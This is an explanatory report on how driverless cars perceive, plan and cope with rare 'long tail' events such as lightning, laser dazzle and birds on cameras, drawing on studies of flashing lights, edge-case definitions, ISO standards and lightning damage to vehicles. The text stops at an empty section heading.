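# Rare and unforeseen events that disrupt self-driving cars: lightning, lasers and birds on cameras

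## How a driverless car senses, decides and gets help

A driverless car travels on public roads without a human driver. Its driving system, the sensors, computers and software that replace the driver, has to handle whatever happens on the road. Most situations are routine, and developers can train and test the software on recordings of many similar ones. Others are rare, such as lightning flashing in front of a camera, someone pointing a laser at the lens, or a bird landing on the sensor housing. Each of these is unlikely on a given mile, but there are so many kinds of rare event that a large fleet regularly encounters one or another. Engineers call these events the long tail.

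The effect of such an event on a car depends on which part of the driving system it reaches first, so this section first explains how that system normally works.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a driverless car is driving down a city street at dusk at 13 metres per second, about 30 miles an hour. Forty metres ahead, a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van. At that speed, the car will cover the distance in about three seconds.

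The cameras pick up the cyclist as a patch of pixels. A camera measures how much light of each colour reaches each point on its image sensor, so the driving system relies on cameras to read signs and to tell a red traffic light from a green one. Cameras don't measure distance, so software has to estimate it by comparing either the views of two cameras set slightly apart or successive frames from one camera. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the trouble this caused the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, whose two camera-guided Mercedes sedans drove on European highways in the 1990s. When another car cut in sharply, the software needed several frames to locate it, a dangerous delay at highway speed.

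Cameras also depend on light from elsewhere, and a pedestrian in dark clothes may hardly show up when there is too little of it. Low sun or oncoming headlights can cause saturation, in which pixels reach the highest value they can record and the detail in that part of the picture disappears. The hardware remedy is a wide dynamic range, the span between the faintest and the brightest light that a sensor can record at once. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its newest cameras can pick out detail in deep shadow while high beams shine straight into them.

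Lidar supplies the distance that the camera lacks. It sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. Light travels about 300 million metres per second, and a pulse that goes to the cyclist and back covers 80 metres, so it returns after roughly 270 billionths of a second. The calculation runs the other way round in the car:

distance = speed of light × travel time ÷ 2

A timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance to the cyclist by 15 centimetres. Each returning pulse gives one point in space, and millions of these points form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Lidar emits its own light, so it works as well at midnight as at noon. But it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, and raindrops, snow and fog can block its pulses. Highly reflective signs can also distort the point cloud, and Waymo says it re-engineered its latest lidar to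 avoid this.

Radar does something similar with radio waves, which pass through fog and spray better than light does. It measures how far away an object is, and it uses the change in the returning wave's frequency to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding. A cyclist riding straight across the car's path produces almost no such change. Radar also gives a coarse picture. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* notes that it is not accurate enough to tell an old tyre on the road from a living animal.

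Waymo's current generation of cars has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres. The cars also have microphones to pick up sirens (Waymo, 2024). Tesla relies mainly on cameras.

The sensors only take measurements. Waymo's *Safety Report* (2020) divides the rest of the job into four questions that human drivers also have to answer: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next and what to do. To locate the car, the software compares live sensor data with a detailed three-dimensional map that the company made beforehand, since GPS signals can drop out. To identify what is around the car, the perception software combines the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position, direction and speed. Combining the data this way is called sensor fusion. It became well known in 2005, when Stanford University's car Stanley won a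 132-mile desert race for driverless vehicles that the Pentagon's research agency had organised. According to Miller, the fused data let radar keep detecting metallic obstacles when dust blocked the view of the camera and lidar.

The cyclist is now on the list, provided that perception has worked correctly. Sometimes it misses an object, which then cannot influence anything the car does afterwards. Popular Science discusses a Tesla that drove into a deer without braking while its driver-assistance software was on. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thought that a small grey deer against grey pavement may have given the neural network (software that learns to recognise patterns from examples) too little information.

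The car also has to account for areas its sensors cannot reach, such as the space behind a parked van. Waymo (2021) describes software that keeps track of another car after it disappears behind a truck, and slows the vehicle before a blind bend because the sensors do not cover the road beyond it.

The software next predicts what the cyclist will do, which may be to continue across the street, turn and ride along it, or stop. It works out several possible paths and how likely each one is, and does the same for every other moving object nearby, of which there may be hundreds. The planning stage then picks a trajectory for the car, meaning a path with a speed at each point along it. Braking as hard as possible is not always the right choice. Mitra gives the example of a small foam cooler falling off a truck on a busy highway with another driver close behind, where an emergency stop could cause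 a worse crash than hitting the cooler.

In Waymo's cars, a separate program then checks the chosen trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can overrule it, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Commands go to the steering and brakes only after this check. The whole process has to repeat many times a second because the car moves 1.3 metres every tenth of a second. As backups, Waymo lists a second computer that runs all the time and can stop the car if the first one fails, a second braking system, and independent power supplies.

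### One network or several

Engineers can build the chain as a modular system, in which perception, prediction and planning are separate programs and each passes the next a result that a person can read. If the car brakes for no visible reason, engineers can check whether perception detected a pedestrian who was not there or planning responded wrongly to a correct detection. An end-to-end system instead uses a single neural network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. Developers train the network as a whole, so it can use details in the images that no programmer thought to list. However, the reason for a given manoeuvre lies somewhere among the network's internal numbers. Miller writes that with Tesla's end-to-end software, there is no way to tell whether the car braked for a red light, a pedestrian or some irrelevant pattern such as a missing manhole cover.

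Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals take a risk by relying on single end-to-end systems, because even the largest models still hallucinate, or produce confident output with no basis, and a car on the road can't start over. Thirumalai has a competing product to sell, and Waymo's own design is closer to end-to-end than his remark suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers train end to end, but which still outputs objects and road features along the way for the separate checking program to check. When something rare happens in front of the car, engineers and other software can look for the mistake in a readable list of objects.

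### With a human watching, and without

People use "self-driving" for two different products. Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates while a human at the wheel watches the road and is ready to take over at any moment. Tesla sells such a system under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A driverless car needs nobody at the wheel, and its passengers need not know how to drive. On the engineering body SAE's automation scale of 0 to 5, driver assistance of this kind is Level 2 and robotaxis such as Waymo's are Level 4.

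In rare events, the distinction that matters most is whether a human is there to take over. When lightning whites out the camera of a car with driver assistance, the human is nominally the backup, but a driverless car has to get through the next few seconds by itself. Waymo argues that miles under human supervision are therefore poor preparation for driverless operation, since a supervisor may handle novel situations without noticing, and the developers then never learn of them. The argument favors Waymo's own strength, but the mechanism is plausible.

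Some systems drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. International rules, reported by UN News (2026) in June, require manufacturers to show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security firm AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules separate systems that need this human, called a "fallback user", from those that do not. If the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

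No driverless car on sale or for hire drives everywhere. Each has an operational design domain, the places, weather, hours and speeds in which its developer intends it to operate. Waymo's *Where you can go* lists a Phoenix service area of 315 square miles, open at all hours. A company or regulator can also narrow the domain. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the department's new powers to limit the size of a company's fleet or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

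When a car cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning that it is stable and stopped, preferably out of the way of traffic. Miller mentions a Waymo that encountered dense fog in San Francisco, pulled over and suspended the trip.

The car can also request remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to its queries or suggest what it should do. The driving system still does the driving. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California about four times per hundred rides in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

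### Who runs driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, is by far the largest driverless car operator in the United States. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that by the end of October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next. It had roughly 4,000 cars that month, and Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, passes on a report that it wants five times as many within 14 months. Waymo says its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

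The most detailed figures come from California, where the Public Utilities Commission publishes data on driverless services. Hubbard found that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Over the whole quarter, its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, nearly half of them with no passenger. An event that happens once in a million miles would happen about 33 times a quarter in California alone, and an empty car is no less likely to meet it than one carrying passengers.

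Tesla's service is newer and its figures are harder to interpret. The company announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not say whether that includes miles with a human supervisor, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. An outside tracker that relies partly on crowd-sourced sightings lists more than 1,300 cars. By early November, Tesla was offering rides with no safety monitor on board in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Some of the cars are two-seat Cybercabs with no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over in an emergency.

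Other companies have also put driverless cars on public roads, among them Amazon's Zoox and, in China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide.

### A flash, a laser and a bird

Three events make good test cases for these systems, because they interfere with the sensors in different ways and for different lengths of time.

A lightning flash lights up the whole scene for a fraction of a second. It can saturate several cameras in the same few frames, whichever way they point, and may be over before the planning software has finished responding.

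Somebody may well aim a laser at a driverless car. The narrow beam may hit only one camera, but it can be intense enough to permanently damage the image sensor. It might also interfere with lidar, which times pulses of laser light and must distinguish its own pulses from others.

A bird perched on the car can block a camera's view. Engineers call this occlusion, the term for any object blocking a sensor's view. The camera still works perfectly, with no excess light or electrical fault, but its images show feathers instead of the road. The bird may fly off within a second, but any droppings it leaves on the lens can block the view until they are cleaned off.

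## What makes an event part of the long tail

Engineers call lightning, lasers and birds "edge cases" or "corner cases", but use those terms in several ways. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), which surveyed people who test driving systems, defines corner cases as "extreme or rare driving scenarios" that may lead to wrong decisions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes edge cases as statistical outliers on the boundaries of the operational design domain. In *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for planning software, corner cases range from altered sensor readings to dangerous encounters with other road users. An event may fit one of these descriptions and not the others, because they combine five separate properties.

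### Rare, unfamiliar, extreme, unforeseen

An event is rare in the world if it seldom happens per mile driven. How often it happens depends on roads and weather, and would be the same if driverless cars did not exist.

How rare an event is in the training data depends on where and when the developer collected the recordings. High-visibility vests are common on city streets, but hardly any will appear in the data if the recording cars avoid construction zones. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives this example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

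An input is out-of-distribution if it differs from a model's training data in a way that makes the model's output unreliable. A shortage of training examples does not always have this effect. A network trained without any turquoise vans will probably still classify one as a van.

An extreme event lies at the far end of some scale, such as brightness or rainfall. Similarly, in older engineering usage, an edge case pushes one value to its limit and a corner case pushes two or more to their limits at once. People who work on self-driving cars mostly treat the two terms as synonyms. Extreme events are not always rare. For example, low sun shines straight into cameras on most clear evenings.

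An event is unforeseen, or an "unknown unknown", if nobody on the development team has thought of it. At naval air stations, Koopman has seen stop signs that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. A developer who hears about those signs has foreseen them, but still has no pictures of them to train on.

Confusing these properties leads to odd classifications. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) points out that an earlier classification listed the traffic jam as an anomaly. Yet BMW and Daimler have automated driving systems that work only in traffic jams.

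### Gaps in the training data

For safety purposes, Koopman defines edge cases as things that are under-represented in the training data or missing from it. By this definition, it does not matter whether a human finds the situation strange or whether it is objectively common.

He explains the idea by picturing the training data as dots on a chart. Suppose the data concerns how slippery the road is. Recordings from dry days form one cluster and recordings from wet days form another. The software should handle a new situation that falls inside either cluster. Point A falls between them and could be a road that is still damp after rain. Without examples of damp roads, the software may arbitrarily treat it as completely dry or completely wet. Point B falls far outside both clusters and could be a frozen or flooded road, where the software has no basis for a response.

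The usual remedy for both gaps is to collect more data, but this works badly for events that are a normal part of driving yet happen too seldom to turn up in a sample, such as oil or sand on an otherwise dry road. Koopman compares them to lottery prizes. A million Powerball tickets would probably not include a million-dollar winner, so a model trained on those tickets would have no examples of the prizes that matter most.

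A scene is harder to handle when everything in it is familiar and only the combination is new. Koopman's example uses a person, a pole and a stop sign, which any decent training set contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two pictures may be nearly identical. A high-visibility vest or a visible construction zone would help to tell them apart, but the construction may be round a corner.

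Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, draws a related distinction in Tech Brew between perceptual edge cases and those that require reasoning about human behaviour. His perceptual example is someone carrying a disco ball down the street. The ball reflects its surroundings, so its appearance keeps changing. Olson thinks general-purpose vision software handles such objects fairly well but that human behaviour is harder. The stop-sign example supports his view, because software could label the person, the pole and the sign correctly and still drive off at the wrong moment.

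Koopman goes further and argues that, unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by a driving system shows that it has met an edge case. This definition is too broad. ISO (2022), the international standards organisation, gives the example of a cruise control that follows the car ahead too closely because its specification was incomplete. More recordings would not correct the specification. Koopman also acknowledges that retraining on a known weakness may fail, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. Missing data is one important cause of mistakes, but engineers still have to check for others.

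### A new object or a changed picture

Schmidt and colleagues turn the data-based definition into a formula. Let x be a sensor reading, such as a camera image, and let y be its correct label, such as "road" or "cyclist" for each part of the image. P describes how likely readings and labels are, judging by the training data. A new reading is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

Corner cases can arise in two ways. In a semantic corner case, the image contains a new kind of object. The object's label almost never appears in the training data, so P(y) ≈ 0, although the image as a whole looks ordinary. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the image conditions have changed, so P(x) ≈ 0 while P(y) > 0. The researchers illustrate the difference with Cityscapes, a collection of street images that includes neither bad weather nor aeroplanes. For a network trained on it, an aeroplane would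 be a semantic corner case and fog would be a covariate one.

Older classifications sort corner cases by level instead: pixel, domain (such as the weather or the country), object, scene and scenario. Schmidt and colleagues assign the pixel and domain levels to the covariate type, and the object and scene levels mainly to the semantic type. Some scenarios fit neither type. A child who runs out from behind a parked car is a familiar sight, but is in danger because the self-driving car could not see the child sooner.

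Taken literally, the formula would make every new image a corner case, because no two camera images match pixel for pixel. In practice, the researchers compare images by the features a network extracts from them and measure how close a new image lies to the training images. Closeness is a matter of degree, as their test with artificial fog shows. In the lightest fog, their detector scored 67.8 at telling foggy images from clear ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the thickest, it scored 98.5. As the fog thickened, the accuracy with which one network divided the images into labelled regions fell from 75.8 to 68.5 out of 100. The fog that was hardest to detect also reduced accuracy the least, though a test with only three fog densities can't establish a general rule.

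The two types can also occur together. The researchers added fog to images of small, unfamiliar obstacles on the road and tested two networks, each set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. One network's false alarm rate rose from 26% in clear air to 45% in light fog, while the other's stayed between 15% and 18% at every fog density.

By this definition, an event also stops being a corner case once developers add enough examples of it to the training data. The label applies to a particular model at a particular time, and the same event may not be a corner case for another company's car.

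### Lightning, birds and lasers under these definitions

Lightning is much rarer in some cities than in others. AEM, which runs a lightning detection network, counted one flash at San Francisco's Golden Gate Park in 2025 and 15 at Los Angeles International Airport, according to its *2025 U.S. Lightning Report*. It counted 28,173 at Miami's airport, 2,533 of them on a single day. Waymo carries passengers in all three cities. Data collected mainly in California would contain almost no lightning, but a car moved from there to Miami would encounter it routinely in the storm season.

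A flash can create either of the gaps on Koopman's chart. At night, it may light the street almost like day while the headlights and street lamps are still on, so the image falls between the daytime and night-time clusters. If it saturates the camera, the white image is far from both clusters. Both are covariate cases, because the street and everyone on it are unchanged. Schmidt and colleagues give overexposure across much of an image as a pixel-level example.

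Bird droppings are foreseeable, and Waymo has called them a surprisingly common problem, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo self-driving cars deal with bird poop in the coolest way*. They still belong in the long tail because each one covers a different part of the view and may hide something different. They also fit the semantic and covariate types poorly. A dropping affects only part of the image, as a new object would, but it adds no object to the road. Schmidt and colleagues have the same difficulty when they paint white boxes over images to imitate a failed sensor. They classify pixel errors as covariate, but describe the white boxes as semantic when they report the test.

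Nobody can assign a stable probability to a deliberate laser attack, because the attacker chooses the car, the place and the moment. Even after a thousand nights without an attack, a popular video of a stalled robotaxi could prompt people to try one. Past counts are a more reasonable guide to future lightning strikes, since a car's vulnerability to lightning does not make strikes more frequent. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and for laser attacks that probability depends on other people's decisions.

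Developers have thought of lightning, lasers and birds on cameras, but they may not have foreseen a particular combination of events, such as a flash that saturates the cameras just as a cyclist pulls out on a wet road.

### A broken part, a triggering condition or an attack

A camera image can turn white because the camera has failed, lightning has struck nearby, or someone is aiming a laser at the camera. The planning software may receive much the same picture each time, but the engineering remedies and the standards differ.

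| Cause | What has happened | Main standard | Camera example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A part or program does not work as designed | ISO 26262 | The camera loses power |
| Triggering condition | Everything works as designed, but the situation exposes a weakness | ISO 21448 | Lightning saturates the image |
| Attack | Someone exploits a security vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 | Someone blinds the camera with a laser |

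ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the dangers that remain when nothing is broken. It describes how a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the specification or in what the technology can do. The result may be hazardous behaviour, which leads to harm if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. In ISO's example, an automatic braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. This happens only when both the triggering condition (the circumstance that caused the mistake) and the insufficiency (the inaccurate perception) are present.

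A single event can fall under several standards. Lightning that dazzles a camera is a triggering condition, but if its electrical surge destroys a component, the car has also malfunctioned. ISO lists other standards for electromagnetic interference. A bird on the lens is a triggering condition, much like the ice-blocked sensor ISO mentions.

Lasers are harder to classify. A light-show beam that happens to cross the lens is part of the car's surroundings and falls under ISO 21448. That standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a deliberate attack falls under ISO/SAE 21434. But a prankster with a laser pointer doesn't hack anything, and the security standard applies only if engineers count a camera's sensitivity to bright light as a vulnerability. They have good reason to, because otherwise the safety and security teams could each assume that the other was handling such attacks.

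The boundaries may shift, since ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision. A newer document, PAS 8800, is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Hodge and colleagues, PAS 8800 requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in their data and models.

### When "edge case" becomes an excuse

On 4 July 2026, a man lit a firework in front of a Waymo at a San Francisco intersection, and the car drove over it as it exploded. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, presents this as an edge case. The same evening, Waymo's cars blocked intersections as more than 100,000 people tried to leave the waterfront. Matthew Raifman, who researches autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that Waymo's failures were foreseeable because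 huge crowds are normal on weekends in a big city. He said some situations are edge cases for autonomous vehicles "but not necessarily edge cases for transportation".

The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made a similar complaint in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, which describes driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. In the accompanying letter of 8 July, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, calls such situations "predictable exceptions" and wants regulators to include them in safety tests. School buses are even more predictable. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls driving past one while children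 get on or off among the most clear-cut violations there are.

Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, told the New York Times that edge cases were becoming less frequent as the company grew and that each one led to improvements. Waymo also cites 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That is strong evidence about average safety, but Tsipursky notes that crash statistics don't count a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

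The term "edge case" is still useful to engineers. In the survey of testers, 58.9% of responses mentioned a lack of diverse corner cases. One respondent wanted scenarios such as a black animal crossing in front of a fast car in heavy fog at night. Testers need a name for these missing cases, and this one helps them find the data. Koopman keeps the term for this reason, although he complains that public relations staff use it to deflect criticism.

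The excuse confuses two meanings of "rare". A fire engine parked across a lane may be rare in a company's training data without being rare on the street or impossible to prepare for. Developers choose what to record and where to launch, so they are partly responsible for gaps in the data. Morrison's letter describes the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes as a "functional insufficiency", ISO's term for a weakness in the vehicle. In ISO's terms, the fire engine is only the triggering condition, and the developer has to fix the car.

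## Lightning as a flash, a surge and a storm

Lightning's light can spoil a driverless car's camera images, its current can damage the car's electronics, and the storm around it brings rain, standing water and power cuts. There seem to be no published reports of a driverless car failing because of lightning, so the evidence comes from tests with other flashing lights, strikes on cars with human drivers, and physics.

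### How a camera records a flash

A camera makes each frame by collecting light during a set exposure time. Each pixel turns light into electric charge, and saturates when it can hold no more. If lightning saturates a large part of the frame, a white van and the bright sky behind it are recorded at the same maximum value, and no later processing can separate them. The risk is greatest at night, when the camera uses long exposures to collect enough light from street lamps. A single flash often consists of several strokes tens of milliseconds apart, so it can spoil more than one frame.

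The flash may also leave the frames after it underexposed. Automatic exposure sets the next exposure time from the brightness of recent frames, so a flash can make the camera shorten its exposure just as the street goes dark again. Engineers can slow this response so that one bright frame has little effect, but the camera then takes longer to adjust when the car leaves a tunnel.

A sensor that adapts faster would ease that trade-off. In *How can self-driving cars see better?*, DeGeurin (2026) describes an experimental one from Penn State, a "photomemristor" about the size of a grain of sand. Its design imitates the human eye, and in tests it adjusted between bright and dark surroundings faster than existing devices. But lightning is harder than a tunnel, because the sensor would have to adapt to the flash and back within a fraction of a second.

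Many cameras also read their pixels one row at a time, from top to bottom, so each row starts and stops collecting light slightly later than the row above. Suppose the camera takes 20 milliseconds to work down the whole image and each row collects light for 5 milliseconds. A stroke lasting 1 millisecond reaches only the rows that are collecting light during it, which is (5 + 1)/20, or 30%, of them. This leaves a bright band across an otherwise normal picture. With the long exposures used at night, the band widens and may fill the frame.

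Cameras with a wide dynamic range often take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one image. Short exposures keep the detail in bright areas, such as headlights, and long ones keep the detail in shadows. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, cite typical exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds for one kind of sensor. A very brief lightning stroke is about 60 times as likely to fall within the longest of these as within the shortest. If the camera takes the three in turn, ten times a second, they fill about 57 of every 100 milliseconds, so the camera has a 43% chance of missing a single stroke.

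Merging exposures works only if the lighting stays the same throughout. When a lightning stroke brightens only the long exposure, the software has to combine inconsistent measurements of the street's brightness. The merged image may be too bright, too dark or low in contrast, depending on how the software combines them.

### What pulsed light did to merged images

Domeke and colleagues produced this conflict deliberately by shining a pulsed light at eight cameras, including a phone, two home surveillance cameras and a driver-assistance device. They also tested most of the cameras with a steady light and irregular flashes to separate the effect of timing from that of brightness.

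The clearest result came from a Wyze surveillance camera. The median brightness of its images was 11.2 in the dark room, 68.2 under the steady light and 81.5 under irregular flashes. Under the pulsed light, the median was 9.0, lower than in the dark room. In all ten trials with the pulsed light, the camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when a scene is too dark. It never did so under the other two lights. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames under the pulsed light were at least 80% dimmer than under the steady light.

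Two other cameras mostly produced brighter images, and another lost contrast in parts of the picture. Merging exposures explains only some of the damage, because a camera that does not merge them also lost at least half its image brightness in more than a quarter of frames, though it rarely went almost black.

The test closest to driving used a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a device that adds driver assistance to an ordinary car. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. The screen normally showed a red path when an object blocked the way and a green one when the road was clear, but under the pulsed light it showed neither. Unlike the area around the cone, the area around a pedestrian became brighter, with glare and a dark band across the image. The researchers could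 not see inside the driving software, so they do not know whether it failed to detect either the cone or the pedestrian.

Lightning is probably less harmful than this light, because a flash has only a few strokes and is usually far away, whereas the researchers used repeated pulses from close by, mostly in the dark. In their daylight simulations, brightness changed by less than about 8%. The study shows that a sudden light can corrupt merged images, but not how often lightning does so.

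The researchers also tried to fix this by discarding the exposure that disagrees with the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, their software found the corrupted exposure every time and cut the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. The method should suit lightning, since it would discard the exposure that caught the stroke. But the prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 1.5 metres. Some newer sensors avoid the problem by capturing bright and dark detail at the same moment.

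### Emergency lights and missed cars

A spoiled image matters only if it causes the software to make a mistake. The nearest tested equivalent to lightning is the flashing light on an emergency vehicle. After 16 crashes in which Teslas running the Autopilot driver-assistance software hit parked emergency vehicles, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used *PaniCar* to study an effect they had earlier named "EpileptiCar".

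Object detectors give each object a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the driving software ignores anything below a chosen threshold. The researchers used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights, which were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the next 15. They then ran four widely used detectors on every frame. Confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but repeatedly dropped below 0.4 in at least three of the detectors with the lights on. One detector scored the car at 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

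The effect also appeared with six other driver-assistance cameras. To check the cause, the researchers used a light meter to measure a set of blue emergency lights, which flashed about 1.3 times a second. The detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate, which is good evidence that the flashing caused the drops.

The type of light made a large difference. The researchers tried 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue set of lights and seven from a red and blue set. With the blue set, one detector still found the car in 90% of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9, but with the red and blue set, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. In recordings made as evening fell, the same detector's lowest score dropped from 0.95 in the brightest conditions to 0.59 in complete darkness.

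These figures do not apply directly to lightning. Emergency lights flash repeatedly and are mounted on the vehicle the detector has to find, while lightning briefly lights the whole street from above. But lightning can probably also make a detector miss a familiar object by suddenly changing the object's colours and brightness.

Feldman, Shams and colleagues say on their project page that they do not know whether the effect was responsible for the Tesla crashes, because they had no access to Tesla's detectors and the cars also had other sensors. NHTSA told the team that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present".

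Software that removes glare made the pictures look better but did little for detection, and retraining the detectors worked better. Real night-time pictures of emergency lights were scarce, so the team added artificial emergency lights to about 27,500 ordinary night images. Retraining on these images and adding a new glare filter raised the lowest confidence scores of two detectors by 0.33. Developers could add artificial lightning to their training images in the same way.

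### Two lost frames

Suppose a flash makes two frames in a row useless. The camera takes 10 frames a second and the car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres per second. During the gap, it covers

13.4 m/s × 0.2 s ≈ 2.7 m

The distance is only 0.7 metres at 36 frames a second, the rate of the Tesla camera in the emergency-light tests. If automatic exposure spoils three more frames at the slower rate, the distance grows to 6.7 metres.

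The driving system does not have to start from nothing after the gap. A tracker, the software that links detections of the same object from one frame to the next, can assume that a cyclist continues at the same speed in the same direction. If the cyclist is actually braking, the error in the predicted position is

½ × deceleration × time²

For a cyclist slowing by 3 metres per second every second, that comes to 6 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and about 38 centimetres after half a second, both small compared with the width of a lane.

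Anything that first appears during the flash, such as a child stepping into the road, is harder to track because the tracker has no earlier position for it. Many trackers also need several detections to confirm an object, so someone first detected one frame before the flash may not be tracked yet. The camera could miss a traffic light changing. The flash may also create hard shadows or reflections on a wet road, which the software could mistake for obstacles.

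Feldman and colleagues found that three common trackers did not make up for the missed detections. But their emergency lights flashed continuously. These trackers work by matching new detections to old ones. A driving system can instead keep an unseen object on its list for a while, as Waymo's does when a car disappears behind a truck. Such a system should handle two lost frames if nothing new has entered the road.

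Lidar and radar could fill part of the gap, since lightning should disturb them much less. Lidar detects only wavelengths close to its own laser's, and it waits just 3.3 millionths of a second for each pulse to return from an object 500 metres away. Lightning emits some light at nearby wavelengths, though, so a close flash might add a few false points or hide weak returns. Automotive radar works at around 77 billion cycles per second, whereas most of the radio energy from lightning is at frequencies millions of times lower. These are inferences from physics rather than test results.

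Lightning flashes can also make human drivers crash. In *Lightning-Caused Deaths and Injuries in the Vicinity of Vehicles*, Holle lists a woman in Maine who hit a utility pole in 2000 after lightning blinded her, and a teenager in Georgia who hit one in 2001 while swerving away from a strike. In California, a flash very close to a car led to a crash that killed two people. Self-driving software has no startle reflex, but it could still brake sharply for an obstacle that isn't there.

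### When lightning strikes the car

A direct strike is much rarer than a visible flash and can do far more damage. According to the National Weather Service's *Lightning and Cars*, lightning usually hits the antenna or the roofline, runs through the outer metal shell and passes through the tyres to the ground. The shell protects people inside a hard-topped metal car with the windows closed, but part of the current can get into the wiring, damage the electronics and leave the car unable to move.

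Holle collected 76 lightning events up to 2007 that involved people inside enclosed vehicles. Lightning damaged or destroyed the electrical system in 17 of them, and the engine stopped or raced in 13. Fourteen vehicles had flat tyres and four caught fire. Holle gathered the cases largely from news reports, which tend to cover dramatic damage, so the counts don't measure how often a strike disables a car.

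Some cars survive lightning strikes almost unharmed. NZ Autocar's *EV struck by lightning but all good afterwards* (2025) describes a BYD electric car in China that was struck twice on one drive. A mechanic found scorch marks on the roof but no fault in the battery, motor or electronics. In KSL's *Driver shares firsthand encounter of powerful lightning strike, truck fire*, however, a Utah driver said that lightning hit his moving truck and started the fire that destroyed it.

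*Risks of Lightning to Automotive Occupants and Electrical/Electronic Systems* describes a test in which engineers struck a vehicle with artificial lightning from a three-million-volt generator. Sparks jumped across the joints in its metal body, and the test destroyed the instrument panel's electronics. According to the paper, a powerful strike can also overwhelm a charging station's surge protection and reach a car that is plugged in. This matters to robotaxi companies, which may have dozens of electric cars charging at one depot.

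Lightning can also affect a car without touching it. A nearby strike creates a rapidly changing electromagnetic field, which drives currents through any long wire. *Modeling effect of lightning induced EMP on wire harness in automobiles* (Song, Colburn and colleagues, 2005) calculated this effect for a car's wiring and found high peak currents that could disturb electronic parts. A driverless car has more cables than an ordinary one, many of them running to sensors on the roof. Metal shielding and surge protection reduce the risk, but how much depends on the design.

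In many ordinary cars, a driver whose engine has died can still steer and brake, though with more effort. But a driverless car needs a working computer, power supply and brake controls to stop safely. Waymo duplicates these parts, but a surge could reach both copies at once. Even a human driver may have few options. Holle's list includes a car in Texas whose engine and brakes both failed, and one in Ohio whose dead power locks and windows trapped two people for over an hour. Robotaxi passengers would need a way to open the doors without electrical power.

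### Rain, standing water and dark signals

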